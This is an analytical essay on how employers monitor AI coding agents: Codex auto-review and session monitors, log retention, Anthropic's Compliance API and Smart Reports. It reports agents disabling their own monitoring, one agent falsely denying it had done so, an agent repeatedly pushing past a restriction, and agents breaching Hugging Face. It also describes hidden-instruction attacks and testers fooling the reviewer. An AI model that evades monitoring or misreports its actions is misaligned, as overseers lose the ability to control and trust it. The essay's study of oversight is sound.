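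Engineers must sign in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace. This applies the company's settings to their sessions and puts their activity in its compliance logs.

### Auto-review

When an action goes beyond these limits, an engineer can approve it once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. With auto-review on, a second Codex agent decides instead. It receives the planned action and the recent context, and checks for data leaks, credential searches, lasting damage to security settings and destructive commands. According to OpenAI, it refuses critical-risk actions and approves high-risk actions only if the user has given enough authorisation. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

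*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the engineer after the other three. Without auto-review, engineers would have faced 720 requests instead of 3. At the invented company in the previous section, where each developer's agents take 500 actions a day, that rate would mean one interruption per developer about every seven working days.

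The reviewer's errors are harder to judge. In a sample of internal sessions from March 2026, it approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved themselves. At most 0.9% were false alarms, and probably fewer, since users sometimes approve actions they shouldn't. In tests on artificial cases, it caught 90.3% of the actions in which an agent had gone too far on its own, and 99.3% of attacks that used hidden instructions to steal secrets, upload files or run malicious code.

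Codex's reviewer did much worse on Yang and colleagues' deliberately ambiguous tasks. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not guarantee security, and their own testers misled it into approving commands. They also track how often users override the reviewer, which suggests an engineer can overrule at least some refusals.

### Why OpenAI locks some settings

Trębacz and colleagues built auto-review partly because frustrated users loosen their own settings. They found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's staff had given the agent very broad standing permissions. Interrupting users less often should make them less tempted to do this, but OpenAI also relies on other measures.

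OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes between requirements, which users cannot override, and defaults, which they can change during a session. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the user. In OpenAI's published configuration, the sandbox and network limits are requirements, while auto-review is an ordinary setting. The security team can vary the configuration by team or user group, so a requirement need not apply to every engineer. OpenAI does not describe how an engineer would ask for a different configuration.

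In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This is a good reason for controls that developers can't switch off. An agent works with its developer's permissions, so it can often change whatever the developer can, and it may mistake an unrelated instruction for permission to do so. An administrator's lock protects against this mistake, which can happen even if every developer is careful and honest.

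OpenAI has not shown that locked Codex settings would have prevented these incidents. The argument supports locking the controls, including the switch that turns logging on, but it doesn't determine how much the log should contain or who should read it.

### How a log can clear a developer

Codex can export a log of prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and network connections that it allowed or blocked. The log includes the text of prompts only if a separate option is turned on, as it is in OpenAI's published configuration. If an engineer asked Codex about a medical appointment or a colleague's pay, the log would therefore contain the question word for word.

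OpenAI wants the prompts because ordinary security software records that a file changed or a program started, but not why. When the software on a laptop raises an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent checks the relevant logs for the original request, what Codex did, who or what approved it, and how the network rules applied. It then gives its analysis to the security team, which has to separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from real incidents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, AI systems at OpenAI triage almost all initial security alerts before human analysts see them.

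Suppose the security software reports that a program under an engineer's account has deleted 4,000 files from a folder that two teams share. (This case is invented.) The alert would be the same in all of the following situations, but the Codex log would not:

| What the log contains | Likely explanation | Consequence for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| A request to empty the shared folder, and the engineer's own approval of the command | Expected behaviour, if the engineer was entitled to empty it | Responsible for the decision |
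| A request to free up space in the engineer's own project, and a command on the shared folder that auto-review approved | The agent's mistake, which the reviewer missed | Cleared of ordering the deletion |
| A request to summarise a document, and a command that matches hidden text in the document | An attack from outside | Cleared, and probably a victim |
| A request to delete the other team's files, a refusal from the reviewer, and the engineer's override | Misconduct, a misunderstanding between the teams, or a stolen account | Under suspicion |

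Without the log, the security team would have only the name on the account. An engineer in the second or third situation would then have to prove, perhaps weeks later and from memory, that the agent had acted unasked. What the agent reports about its actions may be false. According to ABC News, in one of the incidents OpenAI reported in October, the agent falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitoring. If the user had repeated this to a colleague, a record of the agent's actions would have shown that the user had been misled and was not lying.

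This is the best argument that a monitor serves developers as well as their employer, and it depends on fairly detailed logging. A log of actions alone would show that auto-review had approved the deletion, but not that the engineer had asked only for more space in their own project. Logging prompts intrudes most on an engineer's privacy, but those prompts may also be the best evidence in the engineer's favour.

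However, prompts can be misleading because people often write them hastily. "Get rid of whatever is blocking this" could look like permission to delete almost anything. Tarre describes a case in which an agent kept trying to get past a restriction, and OpenAI found that the agent's instructions had encouraged this. OpenAI rewrote the instructions, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them. A less generous employer might have blamed whoever wrote the instructions. OpenAI publishes no error rate for its triage agent, and a security analyst who starts from that agent's summary may be slow to notice that it has misread a prompt.

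### The review of every session

The triage agent reads an engineer's logs only after an alert. A separate system, which OpenAI disclosed in March 2026, reads practically all sessions, with less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic outside its coverage. Tarre reports that it uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model and reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's internal reasoning and the results of its tool calls, and assigns a category and severity level to anything suspicious. People see only the sessions that it flags.

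Over five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real session triggered a highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent scheming against its users.

"Tens of millions" means at least 20 million, so the system read at least 20,000 sessions for every moderate alert. It must have read even more for each case of real misbehaviour, because the 1,000 alerts include the tests. The security team gets about seven alerts a day, which is manageable. An engineer could object that the company searches 20,000 sessions to find one that deserves attention.

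The seriousness of the objection depends largely on whether it matters that a machine does the reading. OpenAI argues that the design limits how much people read. This does protect engineers, few of whom would prefer a colleague browsing their sessions at random. But the system still processes everyone's questions about health and pay, and the people who set its thresholds decide which of these a colleague will see. The 1,000 alerts are also not a full count of the sessions people opened, since Tarre gives no figure for alerts below moderate severity.

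The benefit of the monitoring is harder to measure than the intrusion. The system flagged every case that employees had reported through other channels, as well as others they had not reported. OpenAI used the findings to improve its safeguards. It has not published how many of the moderate alerts turned out to be real problems, and it concedes that it cannot yet confidently measure how many problems the system misses. Employees' reports are a weak check for missed problems because people report only what they notice.

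The same uncertainty affects the most reassuring figure, zero cases of the most serious kind found in 20 million sessions. If the system catches every such case, that result suggests a true rate below about one in 7 million. If it catches only one in ten, the true rate could be as high as one in 700,000, or about 30 cases among those sessions.

Monitoring also helps only if somebody acts on the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the company failed to act on this and other warnings. The breach started in a testing environment rather than an engineer's coding session, so it does not contradict the March figures. But it weakens the assumption that more monitoring would have prevented the breach, because OpenAI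 already had the alert.

### What OpenAI means by "operationally"

OpenAI says that, in addition to triage, it uses the same telemetry "operationally" to track how internal adoption is changing, which tools and connectors the agents use, how often the sandbox blocks an action or asks for approval, and where the rollout needs adjusting.

Some of this monitoring benefits engineers, because a security team that counts how often its rules interrupt people can find the rules that block too much. Measuring adoption, by contrast, shows the company whether employees are using a product it wants them to use. If OpenAI collected the logs for security and later used them to measure adoption, that is a mild form of function creep. If it planned both uses from the start and told its staff, the monitoring simply has two purposes.

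The sentence does not show that OpenAI judges individual engineers by their logs. All the uses it lists would work with team or company-wide totals, but OpenAI does not say whether it removes names before calculating them.

Other evidence shows that OpenAI measures each employee's use, but not that it does so with the security logs. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) quotes the chief executive as saying that the company's "token leader" uses about 100 billion tokens a month (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes). Somebody must have compared employees to identify the leader. Altman gave no name and seemed impressed rather than critical, but a company can use the same ranking to find the employee who uses the fewest tokens.

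*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how customers and OpenAI's staff use Codex. On 11 June 2026 the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours, while those at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours a day by running several at once. Calculating these figures requires a total for each person. The researchers also linked usage to internal records of job function, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) published results by department. For example, the median employee's token output in June was 56 times higher than in November 2025 in Research, and 13 times higher in Legal.

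Johnston and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort the requests so that no researcher had to read them, and they published only aggregate results. Still, the classifiers labelled requests as software development, other work or personal use, and the researchers compared the resulting profiles of a small sample of employees with their job titles in HR records. If names were attached, a manager could use such labels to see who was using the company's agent for hobbies or family finances. The study contains no sign that anyone did this, but it shows that OpenAI can link what employees ask an agent to their HR records and did so for this research.

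Employers who buy Codex get a simpler, ready-made version of this. OpenAI's *Governance* describes a dashboard with a table that ranks users by credits, tokens or current streak. Employers can also export each user's daily activity, with email addresses if they allow them. OpenAI leaves out lines of code, which it calls a noisy measure of productivity that can encourage the wrong behaviour, and offers no performance scores. A ranking by tokens has the same flaw, since an engineer can climb it by giving agents pointless work. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's own managers use this table.

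Limiting use of the logs to security purposes would not necessarily keep them from being used against employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI's security team searches for the sources of press leaks with a version of ChatGPT that can read employees' Slack messages and email. The report does not mention Codex logs, but if it is accurate, the security team's work includes investigating employees.

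### What the account leaves out

OpenAI wrote its May account for security teams at other companies, so its staff policies may answer questions that the account does not, such as how long it keeps its engineers' prompts. OpenAI stores customers' compliance logs for 30 days, and customers who want to keep them longer have to download them. Employers can keep the logs that Codex exports separately in their own systems for as long as they choose. A short retention period can protect engineers, but if somebody blames an engineer for a deletion six weeks afterwards, the record that would have cleared them may be gone.

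OpenAI also does not specify whether an engineer's manager can read the logs. It says the security team reads the triage agent's analysis, but does not say who uses the logs for operational purposes. It does not describe what engineers learn about the monitoring, either. They can read the company's blog, which gives more detail than many employers provide, but they cannot learn from it whether anyone has opened one of their own sessions.

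OpenAI's description mentions no way for engineers to appeal a report. An engineer can override a refusal from auto-review and continue the task, but that doesn't help if the triage agent has wrongly reported them. The case goes from the triage agent to the security team, with no described step at which the engineer sees the log or explains the prompt. In practice, the security team may well ask the engineer. If it doesn't, the record helps the engineer only if someone in security reads it carefully enough to notice that the agent was at fault.

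## Anthropic's Compliance API and how long session records are kept

A wrongly accused developer has far more time to find logs that could clear them under Anthropic's six-year default retention period than under OpenAI's 30-day period. But managers, opposing lawyers and intruders also have more time to find everything else the developer typed.

Employers obtain the transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets a company's software fetch records of how its staff use Claude. In August 2026 Anthropic extended the API from chats to the coding agent Claude Code and to Cowork, an agent for general office work. This coverage began as a beta for customers on the Claude Enterprise plan, and Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* now describes it as stable for both agents.

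### Which sessions the API covers

Whether the API covers a session depends on how the developer connects to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, it includes Claude Code sessions on the developer's own machine if the developer has signed in with the employer's Enterprise account. It excludes sessions that use a key from Anthropic's developer platform, sessions that go through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, and Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud. An employer might therefore be able to fetch a transcript for only one of two developers who do the same work with the same agent.

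Anthropic makes the record on its own servers, from the requests the agent sends to the model. It installs nothing on the laptop, so the developer has no new program to notice. Only the primary owner, the most senior administrator of the company's account, can switch the API on. Anthropic captures no transcripts of local sessions while the API is off, so an employer that switches it on after an incident cannot recover the session that caused the incident.

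Each session record includes a user ID and an email address, both of which Anthropic describes as verified. After an employee leaves, the API stops returning the email address but still returns the ID. A company that has kept a list matching IDs to names can therefore still identify a former employee's sessions.

### What a transcript contains

A transcript includes the developer's prompts, Claude's replies, and the text of tool calls and their results, but not images, PDFs or the model's internal reasoning. By default the API cuts each tool input or result to 10,000 bytes, but on request it returns up to about a megabyte. Anthropic warns that "nothing masks URLs, credentials, or personal data", so the transcript of the payment test would include the production password.

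An email archive can contain all these too, but people usually write an email for a particular reader and reread it before sending. They type to an agent much as they think, with half-formed ideas, guesses about whose fault a bug is, and questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. A transcript also contains material the developer never typed, because the agent reads files and the API returns their text. The developer in the example may not have known that the password was in the settings file.

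This makes a transcript easy to misread. Anthropic warns that project instruction files, which colleagues may have written, appear as ordinary messages from the user. The same applies to skills (reusable instructions for the agent) when the agent program sends them as message text. A lawyer or personnel officer who reads "delete old records without asking" under the user's role could take it for the developer's request. This matters in the case of the 4,000 deleted files, where the developer's defence depends on who asked for what.

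The transcript shows what the developer asked Claude to do and what Claude returned, but not what happened on the machine. Anthropic does not capture a reply that the developer cancels before it finishes, so a developer who stopped an agent halfway through a dangerous plan might have no record of the plan. Telemetry is a better source for who approved an action, at least with agents that record approvals, and the transcript is better for the original request. An investigator would want both, and Anthropic includes matching user identifiers in the two records so that a company can join them.

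### Who can obtain the record

Anthropic's technical documentation lists audits, eDiscovery and data loss prevention (DLP) as uses of the API. Anthropic offers separate analytics interfaces for usage and costs, and describes the Compliance API as a source of records for security, legal and compliance teams. Those are the intended readers, but a compliance officer who has downloaded a transcript can forward it to a manager, and only the company's own rules would stop that.

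A company needs an access key to read transcripts. The primary owner can create one that covers every linked organisation in the corporate group, while other owners can create keys for their own organisation. The key's user cannot request only one person's local sessions, so an investigator has to list everyone's sessions for a period and then open the relevant ones. The intrusion on colleagues is small because the list contains names and times but no conversations, though the list does show who was working with an agent outside normal hours.

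Logging provides some check on investigators. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* explains that each call to the API creates its own log entry, identifying the key used. If four analysts share a key, the entry doesn't show which of them made the call. The log also goes to the employer, not to the developer whose session someone opened. Under Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, enrolled customers receive a similar log entry when Anthropic's staff view their content, including Claude Code sessions. It would be technically simple to notify developers in the same way when their own employer views their sessions, perhaps after a delay to avoid warning a suspect.

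Outside companies may hold copies too. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists more than 50 products that can connect to the API. Some are archives for financial firms, which must keep certain business records for regulators to inspect. Others look for insider threats, meaning employees who might harm the company. Harmonic Security offers to detect leaks and to break down how staff use AI by team, department and location. An employer could buy such a product to protect customers' data and also receive a report on its staff.

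In a lawsuit, the company's lawyers can search the transcripts before they hand any over. The opponent may be a customer whose data leaked, or a developer the company fired for something an agent did, and the transcript could win the developer's case.

An intruder with a stolen access key could read every transcript the key covers, without needing legal grounds. Intruders might also find copies in the company's archive, at an outside vendor or in plain text on a developer's laptop. Passwords would be the most immediately valuable information stolen, but also the easiest to make worthless, because the company can replace them. The company couldn't undo the exposure of a developer's question about a medical condition.

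### How long each provider keeps its records

| Record | Period | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local session transcripts | Six years by default, or the employer's own period, with a minimum of 30 days. 30 days at most for customers set up for American health privacy rules. | Employer |
| Claude activity feed (events such as logins and file uploads, without prompts or replies) | Six years | Anthropic |
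| Codex, compliance logs | Up to 30 days | OpenAI, though the employer can download them and keep the copies |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, prompts and responses under a retention policy | Any period, including forever | Employer |
| Cursor, prompts and code | Not stored by the model provider for most models. Hooks can send copies to the employer. | Cursor's contracts, and the employer for its own copies |
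| Cursor, transcripts that a team has shared | Automatic deletion after 30 to 365 days, if the employer turns it on | Employer |

OpenAI's 30-day limit applies to Codex sessions that developers start with a ChatGPT login. These exports exclude sessions that use an API key. For chats, OpenAI instead lets Enterprise customers set their own retention period for their ChatGPT workspaces, with a minimum of 90 days.

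Microsoft's retention rules cover its office assistant and several other AI products, but not GitHub Copilot, its coding tool. They are still a useful comparison because the design is so different. Microsoft copies each prompt and answer into a hidden folder in the employee's own mailbox, which the employee can't open but compliance staff can search. If the employee deletes a chat, the copy stays searchable until the retention period ends. Even a policy of deleting messages after one day can take 16 days to carry out. Microsoft warns that the messages visible in an app don't reliably show what it has retained.

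Cursor leaves more of the decision to the employer. Its audit log omits prompts and code, and Cursor suggests that customers who want a record of them use hooks to make one. The deletion setting for shared transcripts is off by default, according to Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening*. A Cursor customer can therefore have a six-year archive or none, and a developer would have to ask which one applies to them.

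An employer can set only one retention period for Claude conversations across the whole organisation, so if the payments team needs a short one, everyone gets it. Lengthening the period later does not bring back messages that have already expired. If the employer shortens it, the Compliance API immediately stops returning older messages, but Anthropic still stores each message for the period that applied when it captured it. If an employer cut the period from six years to 30 days, its developers might think that Anthropic had deleted last spring's sessions, when it had only stopped showing them to the employer.

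A security team also can't use the API to delete individual session records, because the session part of the API is read-only. If a DLP scan finds the production password in a transcript, the team can replace the password, but the transcript stays until the retention period ends.

### What zero data retention removes

Zero data retention prevents most of this storage. After the payment test, Anthropic would keep neither the password nor the two personal questions.

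The content still travels to the provider. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*, a comparison from July 2026, describes a test of Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's SpaceX. A researcher intercepted its traffic and found that it was uploading entire code repositories, including a fake password planted in a settings file. SpaceX then added a privacy command, but the researcher found that it changed what the company promised to keep, not what left the machine. Arize sells software that records agent sessions, so it benefits from worries about uploaded code, but the researcher published the test for others to repeat.

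Claude Code still saves a plain-text transcript on the laptop by default, and an employer can still collect telemetry in its own store. Anthropic also still keeps content that its safety systems flag, for two years according to Arize. If customers who use Claude Code with API keys leave metrics logging on, Anthropic may also retain "productivity data such as usage statistics". Statistics about a slow week can therefore remain after the conversation that might explain it is gone.

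Coverage can also fail by accident, because Anthropic enables the setting separately for each organisation and it doesn't apply to developers who sign in with personal accounts. Coverage also depends on the model. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, unless it expressly authorises an exception or the customer uses a newer arrangement that puts the safety data in the customer's own storage. According to Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance*, Cursor has zero-retention agreements for most models, but Anthropic stores what developers send to Fable, so requests to Fable fail until an administrator accepts the retention terms. Acceptance applies to the whole team, although administrators at Enterprise customers can restrict the model to certain groups.

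An employer that wants the best model may therefore have to give up zero retention. Developers do not make that decision, and one who joined when nothing was stored might not learn that records are now kept.

### Legal holds and court orders

A legal hold can keep records longer than a company's retention period. When a company expects a lawsuit, it generally has to preserve material that may be evidence, so its lawyers issue a hold, an instruction to stop deleting that material. Microsoft's system can suspend permanent deletion for a whole mailbox, which is simple and reliable but preserves the employee's personal questions to Copilot along with the relevant messages.

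Anthropic advises customers to export what they need before it expires, and to record where each item came from and when, with a hash of its content, so that they can later prove nobody altered it. A lawyer could export only the sessions in dispute, which is better for everyone else's privacy. But the retention setting doesn't apply to the exported copy, so somebody has to remember to delete it when the case ends.

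Courts can also override the provider's promises. AL-Maamari (2025), in *Can You Trust Your Copilot?*, compared the privacy terms of five coding assistants and found that court-ordered retention at OpenAI contradicted what the company had told users about deletion. In the best-known such order, issued in May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York told OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers. According to OpenAI, it did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or customers with zero data retention. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

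Almost none of the people who wrote those conversations were involved in the dispute. The case is weak evidence of how courts will treat an employer's agent transcripts, since the order mainly concerned consumers' chats and a copyright claim. It does show that a court may treat AI conversations as ordinary evidence, and that promising to delete data protects it less from such an order than never storing it.

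### Long and short periods compared

At a hypothetical company, 2,000 developers each run five agent sessions per working day. The store would hold about 200,000 sessions with a 30-day retention period, 2.5 million with a one-year period, and 15 million with a six-year period. An intruder who gets in once can copy every stored session, so the six-year default exposes about 73 times as many sessions as the 30-day minimum.

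Each extra year of storage adds the same number of sessions but probably helps investigators less than the year before. Someone usually notices a deleted folder within days, but an intruder may go unnoticed for months, and a customer may sue years after a leak. Such delayed cases are the best argument for a long period, because a company cannot know in advance which session will matter. But they are rare, and a legal hold covers those that a company can foresee. Anthropic doesn't explain in its documentation why the default is six years. Employers subject to European data protection law would need a reason to keep that default, because the law limits storage to what the purpose requires.

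One compromise is to keep metadata longer than content. Anthropic already does this for chats. An employer can have chat content deleted after 30 days, while the activity feed keeps events for six years. For agents, an employer could store telemetry on commands and approvals for a year and transcripts for a month. After a month, nobody could read the question about pay. But someone investigating the deleted files after that would have only the approvals, without the prompt that could clear the developer. The compromise also does little to prevent labour surveillance, because a manager can count active hours or rejected edits from the metadata alone.

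An employer could also delete sessions early unless a monitor has flagged them. Anthropic does something similar with its own API customers' data, which it deletes within 30 days unless it needs the data longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. An employer could set Claude Code's retention period to the 30-day minimum and export the flagged sessions. The value of this depends on the monitor. At the invented company in the section on data loss prevention, the monitor flagged about 5,000 of a million daily actions. Keeping only those would cut the stored actions by 99.5% and greatly improve privacy. But 625 of every 626 actions kept would be harmless, and the evidence on two of the ten harmful actions each day would be lost. The rule would also delete ordinary sessions that could show a developer had behaved sensibly. Letting developers mark sessions to keep would partly fix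 that with little effort.

Redaction removes secrets before storage. AL-Maamari found in mid-2025 that four of the five assistants relied on users to keep secrets out of their prompts, and Anthropic's transcripts still contain whatever reached the model. One of the listed products, Cribl, can mask data on its way to the employer's other systems, but this changes only the copy sent there. Masking works best on passwords with a recognisable format, and investigators lose little if the system replaces each one with a label. It works badly on personal questions, which have no such format, and a filter strict enough to remove them would also remove some of the prompts developers need to defend themselves.

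Anthropic also offers "inference hooks", which send each prompt to a server run by the employer's security team or its vendor. The server allows or refuses the prompt before Claude answers it. This could keep a pasted password out of the transcript, but the server may keep its own copy of every prompt, and the checks have the same problem with false alarms as DLP.

A workable policy would probably combine several of these measures: keeping transcripts for a few months, keeping a narrow record of commands and approvals for longer, masking passwords in every exported copy, and giving developers a right to preserve sessions they may need. None of this requires new technology, though with Claude the employer would have to run part of it in its own archive. Employers have less incentive than developers to make these changes, since the default requires no work and the personal questions in the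 stored sessions are the developers'.

### Whether employers have disciplined anyone over a session

According to *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026), nobody had shown by the end of September 2026 that any employer had disciplined an employee over what they typed into a company AI tool. Such punishment is the obvious fear when employers can read what developers type to agents.

This is one writer's reading of the public record, which would miss most cases. Employees rarely publish the warnings they receive, and those who settle a dispute often agree not to discuss it. The Compliance API had also covered Claude Code for less than two months. So the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such discipline does not happen, though it is a reason not to claim that it is common.

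Employers have searched other stored records for misconduct. Illingworth reports that the British telecoms company BT, after a single report of misuse at its Dundee contact centre, reviewed three months of Microsoft Teams messages and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. Both won unfair dismissal claims, with awards of £26,396 and £31,553, and the judge found that the managers had approached the matter with "a completely closed mind".

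An agent transcript would give such managers more material than a chat between colleagues, and more that they could misunderstand. The two BT employees could at least explain messages they remembered writing to each other. A developer might have to account for a hasty prompt from three years earlier, in a transcript that mixes the developer's words with instructions from files and leaves out the agent's reasoning. The tribunal vindicated the BT employees, but it took a year, and BT had read their messages by then.

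## Anthropic's Smart Reports and the use of sessions to assess work

Employers on the Claude Enterprise plan can use a feature called Smart Reports to have Claude read a team's sessions and write a report on them, whereas BT's managers had to go through three months of messages themselves. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) announced on 28 October that the feature was generally available on the plan. Employers use it to find out what their teams do with Claude and what that costs. It is not a security tool, since it neither blocks actions nor looks for leaks.

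### From transcripts to a report

According to Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, an administrator chooses a team, a period of up to 28 days and the products to include (chat, Claude Code or Cowork), and can add questions for Claude to answer. Claude then reads a sample of the team's transcripts, groups the sessions by type of work, adds the spending on each type and writes up its findings, usually within a few hours.

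Clicking on a type of work opens a list of its sessions, ranked by cost. Each entry has a date, the product used, the kind of output and a one-paragraph summary. Other parts of the report list the most expensive sessions and those that scored highest for complexity, time saved and how long Claude worked on its own. The report also counts "frictions", such as failed tool calls, sign-in problems, output that didn't match the request and repeated rework. Sessions that produced nothing usable appear only as a total with their cost, as do personal or off-topic ones. The report ends with recommendations, such as turning a task that several people keep repeating into a shared skill.

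### What the safeguards enforce

Anthropic has built in several protections for employees, and most of them are more than promises. But each has a gap:

| Safeguard | What enforces it | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports are off by default | Software | An owner of the company's account who turns them on |
| "User" appears in place of each name | Software, unless an owner allows attribution | A summary that fits only one person |
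| Each unmasking creates a log entry | Software | A manager who works out the name without unmasking anyone |
| Sessions on restricted topics have no summary | Software, once Claude has recognised the topic | A session that Claude fails to recognise |
| Administrators can't ask about restricted topics | Software | Possibly a question that approaches the topic indirectly |
| Employers should not evaluate individuals | Instruction only | A manager who ignores it |

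The default setting stops a team lead from starting reports alone. It doesn't help developers once their employer has decided to use the reports, and Anthropic's setup instructions include no step for telling the team. *Can My Boss See This?* (Heil, 2026) notes that Anthropic's usage policy does require employers to disclose employee monitoring. The *Usage Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) lets Anthropic warn, restrict or cut off customers who break its rules, but Anthropic would have trouble finding out that an employer hadn't told its staff.

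Hiding names protects developers' identities much better in a large department than in a small team. Suppose the developer with the failing payment test belongs to a team of five and, this time, asks no personal questions. The report has an entry for 3 November about a payment test that took three rounds of rework. The team lead, who assigned that test the day before, knows whose session it was. Anthropic lets owners give team leads access to reports on their own groups, so that "the people closest to the work" can act on the findings. Team leads are also the most likely to recognise a developer from a summary, and they often write the developer's performance review.

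The support page gives no minimum team size, and administrators can create groups by hand. If the software accepts a group with one member, "User" can only be that person. A manager with access to Anthropic's other statistics could also identify people by matching dates. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Analytics API reference guide* describes a feed that lists each person's email address and how many Claude Code sessions they ran each day. If only one member of the team used Claude Code on 3 November, the date identifies them. A minimum group size, enforced in software, would make both methods harder.

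If an owner allows attribution, the report still shows "User" until the reader clicks a control to reveal names and session IDs. Anthropic doesn't mention requiring a reason or a second person's approval. The click creates a log entry, but Anthropic does not specify who reads the log. If the administrator who revealed the names also checks the log, the entry is no deterrent. Sending the entry to the company's privacy officer, or to the developer after a delay, would be a stronger check. Even then, the log would not cover the team lead in the example, who never has to click the control.

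The restricted topics include health, protected characteristics such as race and religion, union activity, complaints of harassment, whistleblowing, political views, personal life, and feelings about a named person. Employers can't turn these protections off, but the protections work only if Claude recognises the topic. In the original payment-test session, the question about a medical appointment clearly falls under health, so the whole session should have no summary. The question about colleagues' pay is less clear, because Anthropic restricts "coworkers discussing pay or working conditions" and this developer asked an agent, not a coworker.

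If Claude misses a restricted topic, the session appears in the report like any other. Anthropic has not published how often this happens. An engineer at Wix, a website-building company, told Anthropic that each of its reports draws on tens of thousands of sessions. To use invented percentages, if 2% of 20,000 sessions touched a restricted topic and Claude recognised 95% of those, it would miss 20. Many of the summaries would probably leave out the personal part, because they describe the work. But those developers could not check, because only administrators and people the report has been shared with can open it.

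If Claude wrongly treats an ordinary session as personal, it does almost no harm, because the employer loses only one summary out of thousands. By contrast, any false alarm from a DLP scanner may interrupt somebody. Anthropic can therefore have Claude restrict any session it is unsure about.

Anthropic states that the reports "should not be used for evaluating individual performance or making employment decisions". This is the most important rule for developers' careers, but the software does not enforce it. Performance is not a restricted topic, so an administrator may be able to ask which sessions show poor debugging and then reveal the names. ActivTrak, a workplace analytics company, describes a stricter design, in which the server that answers questions about its data does not judge individual performance or recommend discipline or dismissal. Managers could still draw their own conclusions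 from the figures.

Anthropic's warning is also statistically sound, because Claude reads only a sample of the sessions. Suppose a developer ran 100 sessions during the period and 10 of them involved repeated rework. If Claude read 40 of the 100, it would usually find between two and six of those 10. Two developers with identical records could therefore look very different, even if Claude classified every session correctly.

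Downloaded copies are another weak point, because a reader can save a report as a web page with its session lists intact, and deleting the original does not delete the copy. The strongest protection is not to store transcripts at all. Smart Reports leave out Claude Code for organisations that have zero data retention for it.

### Analytics that name each developer

A manager can rank developers without Smart Reports. Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans* describes a list of top spenders and a leaderboard that ranks Claude Code users by pull requests (proposed code changes) or lines of code. Administrators can export the leaderboard. Owners can download a file with each person's email address, requests, tokens and spending for any period in the last 90 days. The feed described in the Anthropic guide adds each person's daily commits, lines added and removed, and accepted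 and rejected edits.

All of this identifies people by name. Neither guide mentions a log of who looks at the figures, and neither repeats the warning against evaluating individuals. Anthropic has thus applied its safeguards to the written summaries but not to the figures.

Collecting these numbers makes some sense, because a company that receives a large bill for one runaway agent has to find out who started it. They also reveal much less about a person's private life than the summaries do, since a count of commits can't show that someone asked a medical question. But they are a worse guide to the quality of someone's work. A developer might spend two days tracking down a bug and fix it by changing one line, while a colleague has an agent generate 3,000 lines of routine tests in an afternoon. The colleague would top the leaderboard and the first developer might appear only among the top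 spenders, whereas a Smart Report would at least have described the bug.

OpenAI leaves lines of code out of its dashboard, but Anthropic ranks people by them.

Using the acceptance rate to assess developers could do more harm than producing a misleading ranking. A developer who rejects many of an agent's edits may be bad at explaining the task, or may be the only person on the team who reads the code. If an employer treats a high acceptance rate as a sign of skill, it rewards developers for approving whatever the agent proposes. Many developers already approve actions without close review, so this incentive would further weaken the review that the security team relies on.

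According to Anthropic, members of Enterprise plans that bill by usage have been able to view their own use and spending by default since 11 July 2026, although the employer can switch this off. This helps a developer who is about to reach a spending limit, but it doesn't show developers how their work appears in a summary or ranking.

### What employers want from the reports

Employers have good reasons to look at how their teams use agents. An agent that works alone for hours can cost far more than a chat, and finance departments want to know what they get for the money. Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* quotes a chief information officer whose finance chief was asking for evidence of a return on the spending rather than cuts. A Smart Report also lets an administrator with billing permission raise a spending limit that is delaying someone's work.

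The count of frictions may be the most useful part for developers. If twenty people lose time because nobody has connected Claude to the company's ticket system, an administrator can often fix that in minutes. The frictions also include approval and sign-in problems, so a report could reveal overblocking. Developers would then have figures to support a complaint that managers could otherwise dismiss.

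The third benefit Anthropic advertises is sharing good practice. An executive at the consultancy Slalom said the reports help the firm decide where to focus training, and Wix uses them to find repeated work that it could turn into skills. Anthropic selected these customers for its announcement, so their accounts show what satisfied buyers like but not how often other buyers are disappointed.

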